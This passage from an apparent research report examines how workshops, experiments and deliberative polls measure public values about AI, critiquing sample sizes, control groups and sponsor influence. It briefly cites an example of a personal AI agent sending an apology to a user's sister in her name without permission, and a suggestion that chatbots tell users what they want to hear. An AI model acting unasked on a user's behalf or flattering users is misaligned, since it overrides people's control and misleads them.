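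The separate questions also make coding easier, because the participant has already said whether something is a benefit or a harm. But the answers don't explain why: a person who lists lost jobs as a harm may be thinking of income, dignity or fairness. The follow-up question about values from the chatbot study would help identify which.

### What small samples can establish

Small samples are more useful for learning which values people hold than for estimating how many people hold them. If a share *p* of a population holds a value, the chance that a random sample of *n* people includes at least one person who holds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a value that 10% of people hold, the chance is 57% with the eight participants of the workshop in China and 77% with the 14 members of the public in Southampton. For a value that only 2% hold, it is 25% with 14 people and 88% with the 106 people in the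 writing task. A writing task is therefore much more likely than a workshop to include people with rare concerns.

The answers of the same 14 people are almost no guide to how common a value is in the population. If only one of them raises a value, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the population that holds it runs from 0.2% to 34%. A value that nobody raises may still not be rare. If 19% of the population holds it, a random group of 14 will include none of those people about one time in 20.

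These calculations are too optimistic, because none of the workshops used random samples and participants don't mention everything they care about. Participants also influence one another. In Basoah and colleagues' first workshop, the stories were about watches, assistants and other practical devices, while those in the second featured a centaur, a vampire and a cat. The researchers welcome this mutual influence as "communal imaginings". Statistically, though, it means that the ten participants provide far fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence, and for some purposes only two, one per workshop.

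When a participant says that agents must not look human, the remark shows that at least one person expressed that view in response to the task. She may have held it for years or formed it during the task. Neither the Southampton workshops nor the Black American ones had a control group, so their results cannot show whether the workshops revealed participants' values or shaped them. In either case, the remark can help pollsters write a survey question. Smith and colleagues suggest following workshops with large surveys, and pollsters could ask a thousand people whether an agent should look human, with "it doesn't matter" among the answers.

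Even with larger samples, the findings depend on how researchers code the material. In the openness workshop, the person who led the coding had also helped to lead the event, and worked from photographs of sticky notes and from written notes of the discussions. Basoah and colleagues took more precautions. Each researcher coded the material separately before the team agreed on themes, and the team invited participants to comment on the results. Participants can correct a coder who misunderstood them, but they are unlikely to notice a theme that the whole team overlooked.

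A stricter test would be to give the same transcripts to two teams with different backgrounds, without telling either what the other had found. If computer scientists and social workers, for example, both concluded that the Southampton participants valued company more than convenience, readers could trust that conclusion more. For others to run such checks, researchers would have to publish their codes with enough of each transcript, including the part about the leaves, to show the context.

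## Experiments on whether fiction and first-hand experience change stated values

Designers have rarely tested speculative objects against a control group, but psychologists and political scientists have run controlled experiments on science fiction, virtual-reality scenes and an algorithm that assigns work. Most of these experiments measured either support for a policy or a single choice, so they can show that people's answers changed but not that their values did.

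### Science fiction and "killer robots"

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human deciding to kill, call them "killer robots". Supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using films such as *The Terminator* to scare the public. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether such films affect opinion of the weapons in a 2018 experiment, which they summarised for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and series they had seen from a list of hits, several of them about killer robots. Half answered this before the questions about autonomous weapons, so that science fiction was already on their minds, and half answered it afterwards. The researchers also tested the effect of calling the weapons "killer robots".

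Neither the order nor the label changed opinion in the sample as a whole. Carpenter had earlier found that including "killer robots" in the name of a campaign to ban the weapons didn't change support for it either. However, people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first.

Young and Carpenter conclude that killer-robot fiction has no significant effect on the general population, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion. Participants did not watch or read any fiction during it, and a list of titles is a much weaker stimulus than a film. With about 500 people in each half, the experiment could also have missed a shift of up to about six percentage points. The result for fans is hard to interpret too, because people who are already uneasy about machines may choose to watch films in which machines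 go wrong.

A finding of no effect is more convincing if the same experiment can detect an effect that ought to be there. For this reason, Hou and colleagues included their articles about catastrophic risks, which did change opinions. Young and Carpenter could have done the same by including a group that had just watched a killer-robot film. In another experiment, people who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role understood such robots more clearly afterwards than people who watched a different film. This changed what they believed about robots, but not necessarily what they value.

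Reasons seem to change opinions more than labels do. The political scientist Michael Horowitz found that support for autonomous weapons rose when survey questions presented them as more necessary. In *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter objected that all his scenarios favoured the weapons. She argued that unprimed answers are the best guide to public opinion, and that researchers should learn the context from respondents' own explanations. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that he had wanted to know how the arguments politicians were likely to use would affect public opposition.

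Carpenter's argument counts against almost all speculative objects, because designers build context into them. But respondents who get no context may supply their own, as they do for the term "AI", and in this case they could draw on *The Terminator*. Asking people to explain their answers, as Carpenter suggests, would therefore help with both speculative objects and survey questions that give no context. When she did this, few people mentioned science fiction, and most gave philosophical, moral or tactical reasons.

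### Stories about the participant's own life

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a speculative object. Participants answered questions about their circumstances, and an AI system used the answers to begin a story in which a policy failure disrupts their lives. They then continued the story. Whenever they paused, the system suggested the next few words, which they could accept or reject. The letter about the agent that apologised to the woman's sister is similar because it puts the technology into her own family.

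The first experiment, with 1,007 people, was about science funding. In one group's personalised story, the participant waits 14 months to see a specialist because the government has cut grants for training doctors. A second group read a ready-made story about a girl cured of cancer by a new immunotherapy. A third used the AI system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment, with 894 people, used the same design but was about a cyberattack on satellites.

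The table shows how much higher the personalised group scored, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Compared with | Science funding | Satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt | Ready-made story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy | Ready-made story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

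An effect of 0.54 means the average person in the personalised group supported protecting satellites more strongly than about 71% of those who read the ready-made story did. An effect of 0.16 corresponds to about 56%. Subtracting the effects shows that the ready-made stories hardly changed policy support compared with unrelated writing.

The risks felt closer in both experiments, but support for the policy changed much more in the one about satellites, perhaps partly because fewer people have a settled view on satellite security. In the science-funding experiment, the personalised story raised support by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the ready-made one among people who knew little about the subject, and by almost nothing among the rest. This would fit with the stories mostly affecting people who are still forming a preference. However, Ashkinaze and colleagues replaced their two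 policy questions with seven new ones for the second experiment, so the topic may not explain the whole difference.

The comparison with the ready-made stories doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation, because the girl's cancer and the participant's long wait are different subjects, and one group was reading while the other was writing. A plain description of a 14-month wait would have been a better comparison. The personalised stories also showed only the harm from spending too little. Participants presumably already wanted to see a doctor promptly and have working satellite navigation, so the stories may only have shown them how a policy affected things they already valued.

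A further analysis suggests that the stories changed opinions mainly by making the risk seem relevant to participants' own lives, and hardly at all by absorbing them in the plot. This finding is tentative because the researchers did not randomly vary how relevant the risk felt. If it is right, the caravan's resemblance to the visitor's own living room may matter more than its fan and coloured lights. The analysis does not address whether opinions formed in six minutes of writing last for weeks.

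### The same dilemma in text and in virtual reality

The trolley problem, a philosophical thought experiment, has two main versions. In the switch version, a runaway train is about to kill five people, and you can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, you can save the five only by pushing a large man off a bridge into the train's path. In written surveys, most people say they would divert the train but not push the man.

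Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Morality*, randomly assigned 40 people, mostly female psychology students, to a written or virtual-reality version of the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a man off a bridge would save people on the track below. Those who read the dilemma had ten seconds to say whether pushing him was acceptable and another ten to say whether they would do it. The others wore a headset that placed them on the bridge behind him. A voice told them they could save the people by pushing him, the people shouted for help, and participants had ten seconds to push a joystick or do nothing.

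In virtual reality, 70% of participants pushed the man. Among readers, 20% thought pushing him was acceptable and 10% said they would do it. When Francis and colleagues repeated the experiment with 60 members of the public, 63% pushed him in virtual reality, while 10% of readers thought it was acceptable and the same percentage said they would do it.

Pucci and Gagliardi (2025), in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, reviewed 29 papers in this field. The table compares how often people sacrificed one person to save several in experiments that used both formats.

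| Dilemma | Participants | Virtual reality | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 60 | 82% | 77% |
| Switch | 40 | 95% | 76% |
| Footbridge | 107 | 43% | 31% |
| Footbridge | 40 | 54% | 41% |
| Footbridge | 82 | 53% | 18% |
| Footbridge (Francis and colleagues, first experiment) | 40 | 70% | 20% |
| Footbridge (Francis and colleagues, second experiment) | 60 | 63% | 10% |
| Footbridge (some participants had drunk alcohol) | 48 | 71% | 13% |

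The gap is always in the same direction, but it ranges from 5 to 19 points for the switch dilemma and from 12 to 58 for the footbridge dilemma. The samples are too small to estimate its size precisely. In Francis and colleagues' first experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the 50-point gap runs from about 23 to 77 points.

The 95% and 76% come from a 2014 experiment by Indrajeet Patil and colleagues, whose participants completed both formats. People who read the dilemmas first often changed their answers in virtual reality, whereas those who began in virtual reality were more consistent. An immersive session may therefore affect later questionnaire answers, so an independent comparison needs separate groups.

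Many of the researchers believe that virtual reality brings out the values people act on. In the experiment with 107 people, those in virtual reality more often explained their choice by its consequences for the people in danger, while those who read the scenario more often mentioned consequences for themselves. One theory is that seeing the victims draws attention to the outcome and away from the wrongness of pushing someone. But when researchers made the harm from doing nothing more visible and audible, choices did not change significantly. Pushing a joystick also differs from killing a man, and a person may do it because they know nobody will die.

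Virtual reality may also affect people's choices by making them excited or rushed. The evidence on excitement is inconsistent. Heart rates rose more in Francis and colleagues' virtual dilemma than in the written one, but people whose heart rates rose more were no more or less likely to push. More aroused participants were less likely to sacrifice one person in one experiment on the switch dilemma and more likely to in another. The ten-second limit can't fully explain Francis and colleagues' result either, because readers had the same limit, although they could first read the dilemma at their own pace.

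Time pressure distorts some answers, though. In a driving simulation with poor visibility, 32 drivers had two seconds to avoid five pedestrians. Of the drivers who had an empty lane to move into, only 62.5% avoided them. The rest presumably didn't want to hit five people, so researchers can't treat every action in virtual reality as a sign of someone's values.

For self-driving cars, the format may matter less. Two experiments, with 85 and 93 people, compared text with realistic scenes, desktop screens with headsets, and slow with fast decisions. Participants generally saved more people over fewer, the young over the old, and women over men, with little difference between formats. But as in the Moral Machine, participants had to choose whom to hit, which could bias the answers in every format, so the agreement doesn't prove that people want cars to favour women.

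Critics quoted by Pucci and Gagliardi also doubt that these scenes are realistic. Participants arrive in an empty landscape without knowing why they are there. In Patil's experiment, they looked down on the tracks from above and faced eight dilemmas in quick succession. More realism would create an ethical problem. The critics propose that if it would be wrong to put someone through an experience in reality, it would also be wrong in a virtual setting that feels real. The same principle could apply to the caravan's invented warning about heart disease.

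### Working for an algorithm

A 2023 experiment tested whether first-hand experience of AI changes people's views on how governments should use it. The researchers recruited US workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, and asked whether they supported using algorithms instead of people for decisions such as where to send police patrols, who should get food stamps and whom to release on parole. Three days later, they offered the workers a job. They told some workers that an algorithm had chosen their task and others that a named member of staff had. They also chose at random which workers got a task described as better paid and more demanding, although everyone did the same work.

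The workers' job was to rate eight comments by experts. Some read mostly positive comments about AI, some read mostly negative ones, and others read about fashion. Four to seven days later, a seemingly unrelated employer asked for their views again. Of the 2,375 workers invited at the start, 1,502 completed this final survey.

Working for an algorithm did not detectably change support for AI in public policy, whether or not workers got the task they wanted. The largest estimated effect was 0.010 on the researchers' scale, with a 95% confidence interval reaching up to about 0.025, whereas reading positive comments about AI raised support by about 0.043. Workers did notice the algorithm, since those whose tasks it assigned were less satisfied and put in less effort.

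The comments also changed the views of people who had initially disagreed with them. Compared with workers who read about fashion, those who read positive comments were 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to decide where to increase enforcement, and those who read negative ones were 8 points less likely. The comments hardly affected views on using AI in decisions about punishing individuals, such as parole. People were most opposed to AI in these decisions from the start, which fits the idea that some opinions rest on a firm value while others are still forming.

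The result on experience may not apply to every encounter with AI. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in the UK, in which direct exposure to generative AI, which produces text or images, made people's attitudes towards it more positive. But using a tool differs from having an algorithm decide what you do, and people can like a tool without wanting the government to use it. They may not connect an experience at work with a decision about parole. Similarly, visitors might leave the caravan with a lower opinion of televisions that monitor them but the same views on AI in hospitals.

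People who use speculative objects to measure opinion can be reassured that a brief experience does not always change it. But most objects also carry information, as the caravan's captions did, and the workers' experiment suggests that such information can still affect opinions several days later.

### An exhibition about the year 2045

Mission Future, an exhibition at the Arizona Science Center, was set in a hotter Arizona in 2045. Visitors could help a brother and sister plan the future of their family ranch, and visit a space company's laboratory. The exhibition was about climate and space, not AI, but Ostman, Anderson and colleagues (2024) describe an unusually detailed evaluation of it in *Mission Future*.

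Evaluators watched randomly chosen visitors or asked them what they had seen, and then gave them a survey at the exit. The average visitor stayed about 15 minutes and used 9 of the 18 exhibits. In the survey, 93% said they had learned at least "a little" about the role of Earth and space science in society, and 45% said they felt "a lot" more confident in their ability to shape the future.

These figures show that visitors paid attention and thought they had benefited. The evaluators didn't survey people before the visit, had no control group and didn't report asking about values, though the exhibition offered many opportunities to ask. At the ranch, visitors had to weigh the wishes of a brother who loved new technology against those of a sister who worried about losing the natural and cultural environment. A quiz at the end sorted visitors into types of future thinker, and about 40% were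 classed as "traditional".

Staff could easily have added a control group by randomly choosing half the visitors to take the quiz and answer some questions about values at the entrance, and giving the other half the same questions at the exit. Both groups would have chosen to come, so a clear difference between their answers would probably be due to the exhibition.

### The missing experiment

In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) argue that researchers should study future technologies by randomly assigning people to different simulated versions of them. They call this "science fiction science" and count the Moral Machine, which they helped to create, as an example. A strong test of speculative objects would randomly assign people to three groups: one would see the object, one would read a plain text with the same content, and one would see neither.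 All three would answer the same questions about values immediately afterwards and again several weeks later.

The letter from the AI agent would be a good object to start with. The first group would receive it, and the second would read a plain list of what such an agent can do, including sending an apology in its user's name. After checking that both groups had understood the same facts, the researchers would ask everyone whether an agent should be allowed to write to relatives without permission, and how much time they would spend checking its messages to prevent this. They should also ask about unrelated policies, as in the workers' experiment, to make sure that the letter hadn't just put people in a bad mood. A different organisation should carry out the later survey, so that participants don't try to repeat their earlier answers.

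If people who read the letter gave the same answers as people who read the list, and both groups differed from the third, the information would explain the change. If the letter had an effect beyond the list's but it disappeared within weeks, the letter would have provoked only a passing reaction. If the extra effect lasted, the letter would have shaped people's answers, though not necessarily for the worse.

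The researchers would also need an open question to find out whether the letter reveals values that an ordinary survey misses. If only the letter's readers mentioned that nobody else should apologise for them, the researchers could then ask the third group directly whether people should always make their own apologies or whether it doesn't matter who writes them. If the third group shared the concern about as often as the letter's readers, they probably held it already but hadn't thought to mention it. If far fewer did, the letter probably created it.

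The experiment would need about 610 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.16 standard deviations, the gap between the personalised and ready-made stories about science funding. For a difference of *d* standard deviations, the number needed in each group is about 15.7/*d*². If the same share dropped out as in the workers' experiment, each group would have to start with about 970 people. At the caravan team's rate of ten interviews a day, one group would take more than three months, but researchers could post 970 letters in an afternoon. They should also test several different objects, because a single letter might work unusually well or badly.

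Even this experiment would face a problem that Rahwan and colleagues describe. People may be poor at predicting how they will feel about a technology once they live with it, and researchers can't check those predictions until it arrives. But personal AI agents are already available, so researchers could contact participants who start using one and see whether those who objected to the apology have stopped their own agents from sending messages.

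## Deliberative polls on AI and their control groups

Organisers of deliberative polls usually give the same surveys to a control group, a second sample of people who do not attend the event. Designers of speculative objects seldom use control groups.

### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin devised deliberative polling in the late 1980s. He now directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which has run more than 150 of these polls, according to *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026). The lab organised its largest poll on AI with Meta and a consultancy, the Behavioural Insights Team, and held it online on 28 and 29 October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States.

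Participants rated proposals about how chatbots should behave, mostly from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). The lab gave them briefings, checked by an advisory committee, with arguments for and against each proposal. Over the weekend, they alternated between small video groups, where they discussed the proposals and agreed on questions, and larger sessions, where experts with competing views answered those questions. Software ran the small groups by managing the queue of speakers, prompting people who had said nothing and stepping in when someone was rude. Groups in Meta's forums had 8 to 12 members, according to Democracy Technologies. Everyone then rated the proposals again individually. Unlike the members of a citizens' assembly, they did not write joint recommendations.

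In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*, Fishkin said that the 2023 forum "revealed the public's considered judgments" about AI, meaning what people would think if they had the time and information to consider it properly. This claim holds only if the participants resembled the public, the event itself changed their answers, and they responded to information and argument rather than to a slanted briefing or group pressure.

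### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

To remove changes of opinion that would have happened without the event, researchers calculate the difference in differences:

effect = (deliberators after − deliberators before) − (controls after − controls before)

One proposal was that chatbots should use a person's past conversations to improve the service "even if the user is not informed". American deliberators' average rating of it fell by 0.96, from 5.11 to 4.15, while the controls' fell by 0.37, from 5.14 to 4.77. The estimated effect of the event is the difference, −0.59, so more than a third of the deliberators' change would probably have happened without it.

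Chang and colleagues compare deliberators with controls on 36 proposals. In the US, 16 of the deliberators' before-and-after changes were statistically significant, but only four remained so after subtracting the controls' changes. Some lost significance because the controls had moved the same way, and others because subtracting a second group's change adds that group's sampling error. For example, support for making chatbots as humanlike as possible without telling users fell by 0.54 among deliberators and 0.12 among controls, but the difference could be due to chance.

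With 36 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about two will come out significant even if deliberation changes nothing. The US had four, which is weak evidence of an effect there. Across the four countries, 30 of 144 tests were significant, compared with about seven expected by chance, so the weekend almost certainly changed some opinions.

The calculation also assumes that, without deliberating, the deliberators would have changed as much as the controls did. The German results cast doubt on this. The largest effect, 1.01 points, was on whether chatbots should rely mainly on sources from the user's national organisations. The deliberators' rating rose from 5.32 to 5.80 while the controls' fell from 6.02 to 5.49, so more than half of the estimated effect came from the fall in the controls' rating. On whether people should be able to use chatbots in their relationships without the other person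 knowing, the deliberators' rating hardly changed (3.16 to 3.04). The calculation still gives a significant rise of 0.45, because the controls' rating fell by 0.57.

In both cases, the German controls had started well above the deliberators. They may have scored unusually high by chance in the first survey and returned to their normal level in the second (regression to the mean). The German estimates are the least reliable, because the two groups there differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the event, compared with one in the US, two in Spain and three in Brazil.

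The share of people who thought AI had a positive impact rose in all four countries: from 49.8% to 54.4% in the US, 56.4% to 61.0% in Germany, 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain and 77.6% to 81.7% in Brazil. Chang and colleagues do not compare these increases with the controls' answers, so it is unclear how much deliberation contributed to them. Trying the technology may also have contributed. The share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 59.5% to 71.3% between the surveys, and Haslberger and colleagues' British experiment found that using generative AI can make people more favourable towards it.

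### Who turned up

YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its opt-in panels for the 2023 forum, and 5,476 of them said they were interested in joining online discussions. The organisers divided those people into two groups.

| | Deliberation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 3,974 | 1,502 |
| Completed | 1,545 | 1,108 |
| Share completing | 39% | 74% |

Chang and colleagues write that people were "assigned" to the groups but do not explain how. Even if the organisers assigned them at random, the comparison stopped being a proper experiment when 61% of those invited to deliberate dropped out. Those who stayed were willing to give up a weekend to talk about AI, while most of the controls only had to fill in another questionnaire.

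Subtracting the control group's change from the deliberators' change removes any constant difference between the groups, such as deliberators having always liked AI more, but not a difference in how readily people change their views. People who attend a weekend of discussion may be unusually open to argument, or may already be growing more interested in AI. In the US, the two groups gave similar ratings before the event, but this does not rule out either possibility.

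The organisers could have avoided the problem by sending the final survey to everyone they had invited, but in 2023 they sent it only to people who had attended. Suppose they had surveyed everyone invited and found that these people changed by 0.2 points more than controls on average, and that 40% of them had attended. If the assignment was random and an invitation alone changes nobody's mind, those who attended would account for the whole difference, and the effect on them would be 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5 points.

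The deliberators were also probably unrepresentative of the public. They made up 9.4% of the people YouGov interviewed. The researchers weighted them by age, gender and education, plus race in the US, and concluded that the results could be generalised to each country's population. But about 60% of the American participants had already used a chatbot, whereas Pew Research Center had found in July 2023 that about 18% of US adults had used ChatGPT. The forum's question also covered similar chatbots, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Weighting by age and education does not correct for an excess of people curious about AI.

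### Polls on AI agents and public decisions

In October 2024, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum on AI agents in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports 887 participants, and the lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) counts another 1,033 people as controls. Because the organisers recruited separately in each country, the forum was effectively five polls, with an average of fewer than 200 deliberators each.

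Participants preferred agents that let users actively choose what the agent remembers about them, according to *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab. They also wanted agents to tell users what they had done and to ask clarifying questions before producing anything. They were more willing to let an agent help with a relationship if the other person knew about it. After deliberating, fewer participants agreed that proactive agents are intrusive, though they still wanted to control them.

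In a Norwegian poll, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024, *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*) asked participants to deliberate on public authorities using AI to help relocate refugees, run a welfare-to-work programme and decide on parole. Once participants knew more about these cases, they were more supportive overall of using AI. The poll had a control group, so it is better evidence than a survey in which well-informed people like AI more. But participants gained knowledge and also discussed the cases, so the poll cannot show that knowledge alone raised support. Testing that would require giving some people the facts without the discussion.

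*A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a deliberative poll on Colorado's AI law that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held in October 2025. The law covered algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, for example in employment, healthcare and housing. The national sample had 202 participants and 273 controls, and the Colorado sample had 52 participants and 67 controls. At these sizes, the national comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation, while the Colorado comparison can reliably detect only differences about twice as large. If Coloradans seemed to change less than other Americans, the small sample might be the reason.

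Colorado has since replaced the law with one that requires transparency, documentation and certain consumer rights. The new law takes effect in January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Opinions about specific clauses of the old law are therefore much less useful in practice, but opinions about who should be held responsible for a harmful decision are still useful.

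Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash took part in an industry-wide forum on AI agents in November 2025, with 503 participants in the US and India. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to high-risk uses if the agent had safeguards, such as asking for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms instead of guessing. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently prioritized knowing when they were dealing with an agent. The lab has announced a second industry-wide forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider range of subjects.

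A rule that agents must ask for approval would have stopped the woman's agent from apologising to her sister, if it covered personal messages. But most people would probably not call an apology high-risk, since it involves neither medicine nor money, so the forum's distinction between low and high risk could miss the action that angered her most.

### Opinions that moved and opinions that held

As Chang and colleagues point out, an opinion that does not change after a weekend of counterarguments is as useful for learning about values as one that does. In 2023, people in all four countries wanted chatbots to limit conversations to friendly companionship and exclude romance, with average ratings above 7 both before and after the event. They also opposed letting people use chatbots in their relationships without the other person knowing. Ratings of this proposal were below the midpoint in every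 country before and after the event, but ratings were above the midpoint when the other person knew.

Opinions changed most consistently on a chatbot's use of past conversations. The table shows the estimated effects after subtracting the control groups' changes. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

| Chatbots should use past conversations | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
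| Even if the user is not informed | −1.15* | −0.46 | −0.49* | −0.60* |
| If the user is informed | 0.05 | −0.39 | 0.90* | 0.00 |
| If the user is informed and can see and delete the history | 0.57* | 0.33 | 0.99* | 0.51* |

Participants became less favourable to chatbots that remember users secretly and more favourable to the version that gave users control. The Spanish participants also became more favourable to the version that only informed users. The effects in the first and last rows have the same sign in all four countries, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Participants apparently applied a value they already held, control over their own information, to a practice that many had not thought about before.

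Meta and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab organised a forum on AI glasses in November 2025 that shows how easily a change in percentages can mislead. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports on 319 American participants, and the lab's *AI Wearables* describes a parallel forum with 250 people in India. The American figures below are from before and after deliberation.

| Proposal | Support | Average rating | Don't know or no answer |
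|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses decide what to record without the user | 18% → 16% | 3.1 → 2.4 | 13% → 4% |
| Glasses choose what to record but ask first | 41% → 46% | 5.6 → 5.6 | 15% → 4% |
| Glasses record only when the user says so | 73% → 86% | 7.9 → 8.6 | 10% → 2% |
| Workplaces and schools set their own rules | 63% → 80% | 6.5 → 7.8 | 7% → 2% |
| No rules for use in public | 36% → 24% | 4.2 → 3.2 | 8% → 0% |
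| Governments decide on use in public | 32% → 39% | 4.1 → 4.3 | 11% → 3% |

Support for letting governments decide on use in public rose by seven points, but the average rating barely changed and the difference was not significant. Most of the increase presumably came from people who had answered "don't know" and now took a side. Deliberation may have helped them form a real opinion, or they may have felt they ought to have one after an event on the subject. A third survey some months later would help show which explanation is right.

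The results also narrow down what participants meant by control. Far more people wanted glasses that record only on command than glasses that ask permission, though both leave the final decision to the user. Participants gave almost the same ratings when the lab asked them to imagine a world ten years ahead in which most people wear AI glasses. However, the same people answered both sets of questions and may have wanted their answers to be consistent.

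The lab surveyed controls before and after this forum too, but its report compares their answers with the deliberators' only for the first survey. The table therefore shows the deliberators' changes without subtracting the controls' changes. In the 2023 forum, such changes often lost significance once Chang and colleagues made that subtraction. The strongest changes here, such as the 1.3-point rise in support for letting workplaces and schools set the rules, are the most likely to remain significant.

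The average can also stay the same while individuals move in opposite directions. It could be 5.6 both before and after deliberation because nobody changed their mind, or because half the participants moved up two points and half moved down two. Researchers who report that opinions were stable should also report how many people stayed near their first answer.

### Sponsors and the choice of questions

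Companies that sell AI have helped to organise most of these polls, but participants have sometimes turned against policies that would suit such companies. In 2023, they turned against letting chatbots use past conversations without the user's knowledge. In 2025, they turned against having no rules for the public use of AI glasses, which Meta sells. These results don't support the crudest version of critics' suspicion that the companies get the answers they want.

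A sponsor has more influence over which questions the organisers ask. All 36 proposals that Chang and colleagues analysed concerned how chatbots should treat their users. None addressed whether companies were developing AI too quickly or whether governments should regulate them more, subjects on which surveys find some of the clearest public opinion. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, the 2025 forum was about difficult trade-offs in technology policy and product development. Someone who would prefer that a company not build a product has little to contribute to a discussion of how it should work.

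Fishkin answers worries about bias by saying that independent advisers check the briefings and that participants question experts who disagree with one another. The advisers for the industry-wide forum included the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology and academics from India. These safeguards can make the discussion of each proposal fair, but they do little about missing proposals. For example, none of the three proposals on what AI glasses should record mentioned the people being recorded. Participants themselves raised bystanders' privacy, but they had no proposal on bystanders' consent to rate.

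The organisers could fix this by letting participants write some of the proposals, as Huang and colleagues did for Collective Constitutional AI. If a pilot group wrote these proposals before the first survey, the deliberators and the control group could rate them in both surveys.

Sponsors also choose which results to emphasise. Meta concludes from the five-country forum that the public there broadly supports "a vision for personalized AI". Stanford stresses in its summary that most participants valued transparency, consent and privacy, and were less comfortable with agents completing tasks in ways they couldn't see. Both statements can be true, but each on its own would give readers a different idea of what people cared about.

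### Reading, talking and conversations with AI

If the briefing material causes most of the change, the people who write it have most of the influence, and an ordinary survey with a good leaflet might produce the same opinions for far less money. In the experiment with online workers described earlier, reading a few experts' comments was enough to change some people's views of AI.

Two older studies tried to separate the effects of information and discussion. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer studied a citizens' jury on a road through a rainforest in Australia. The jurors' attitudes changed more while they were gathering information than while they were discussing it. But the jury had only a dozen members, and discussion came last, when the jurors may already have made up their minds.

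*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), by Cynthia Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, reports a deliberative poll in New Haven, Connecticut, with a cleverer design. All participants received a briefing on two local subjects, the expansion of an airport and the sharing of tax revenue between towns. Half discussed the airport first and half discussed tax revenue first, and the researchers surveyed everyone at the midpoint. By then, both halves had received the same material but discussed different subjects, so any difference between them came from the sessions. This design also avoids the problem of dropouts, because everyone in the comparison had turned up. The sessions changed opinions on tax revenue considerably and on the airport only slightly. The airport was already a prominent local controversy, while few people had thought about sharing revenue. This suggests that discussion matters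 most where people have few settled views, as is still true of many questions about AI agents.

The lab could easily use this design for AI. Half the participants could discuss agents' memory on Saturday and their spending limits on Sunday, the other half could do the reverse, and everyone could answer a short survey on Saturday evening.

Fishkin's broader reply is that a deliberative poll tests good conditions as a whole, which are meant to include reading. That is reasonable if participants learn from the briefing. In the forum on AI glasses, the share who could identify a correct description of frontier AI rose from 51% to 79%, and the share who could define a chatbot's "hallucinations" rose from 38% to 55%. But only 13% knew what kind of data language models use, about the same as before. The participants had learned vocabulary, but few had learned much about how the systems work.

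Hewitt and colleagues tested whether people's views move in the same direction without a group or a briefing. They recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific and took 65 proposals from four earlier deliberative polls. About half came from the 2023 Meta forum, and the rest concerned taxes, benefits, voting and climate policy. Each participant rated the proposals on one topic, chatted with one of six AI models and rated them again. Three quarters discussed their assigned topic, and the rest, the control group, talked about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

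On average, the conversations moved opinions in the same direction as the deliberative polls had. The association was statistically significant for the Meta proposals (p = 0.01) and for the others (p = 0.02). These p-values do not measure how strong the association was, and the conversations and the polls could still have moved opinion on some proposals in opposite directions. People who talked about travel showed no such pattern, so neither answering the questions twice nor simply using a chatbot explains it. The six models had very similar effects.

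One explanation is that people in both settings reacted similarly to the same standard arguments. In that case, much of the change in a deliberative poll would come from the arguments and would not require a group, and the results would depend less on who is in the room. A less reassuring possibility is that the briefings and the models share a bias, since both draw on published expert opinion. Hewitt and colleagues treat similarity to deliberative polls as a sign that a model's influence is healthy, but they accept that whoever selects the briefing material can't be perfectly neutral.

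The two procedures also had different effects on disagreement. In the earlier polls, participants' opinions moved closer together, and the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on the 0–10 scale. After the AI conversations, opinions were slightly more spread out than before, and the gap between the parties had not changed significantly. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may tell users what they want to hear, unlike a stranger with different politics. They did not test this, and their participants were recruited years later from a different source. Still, the result suggests that people who talk to one another mainly gain an understanding of those they disagree with.

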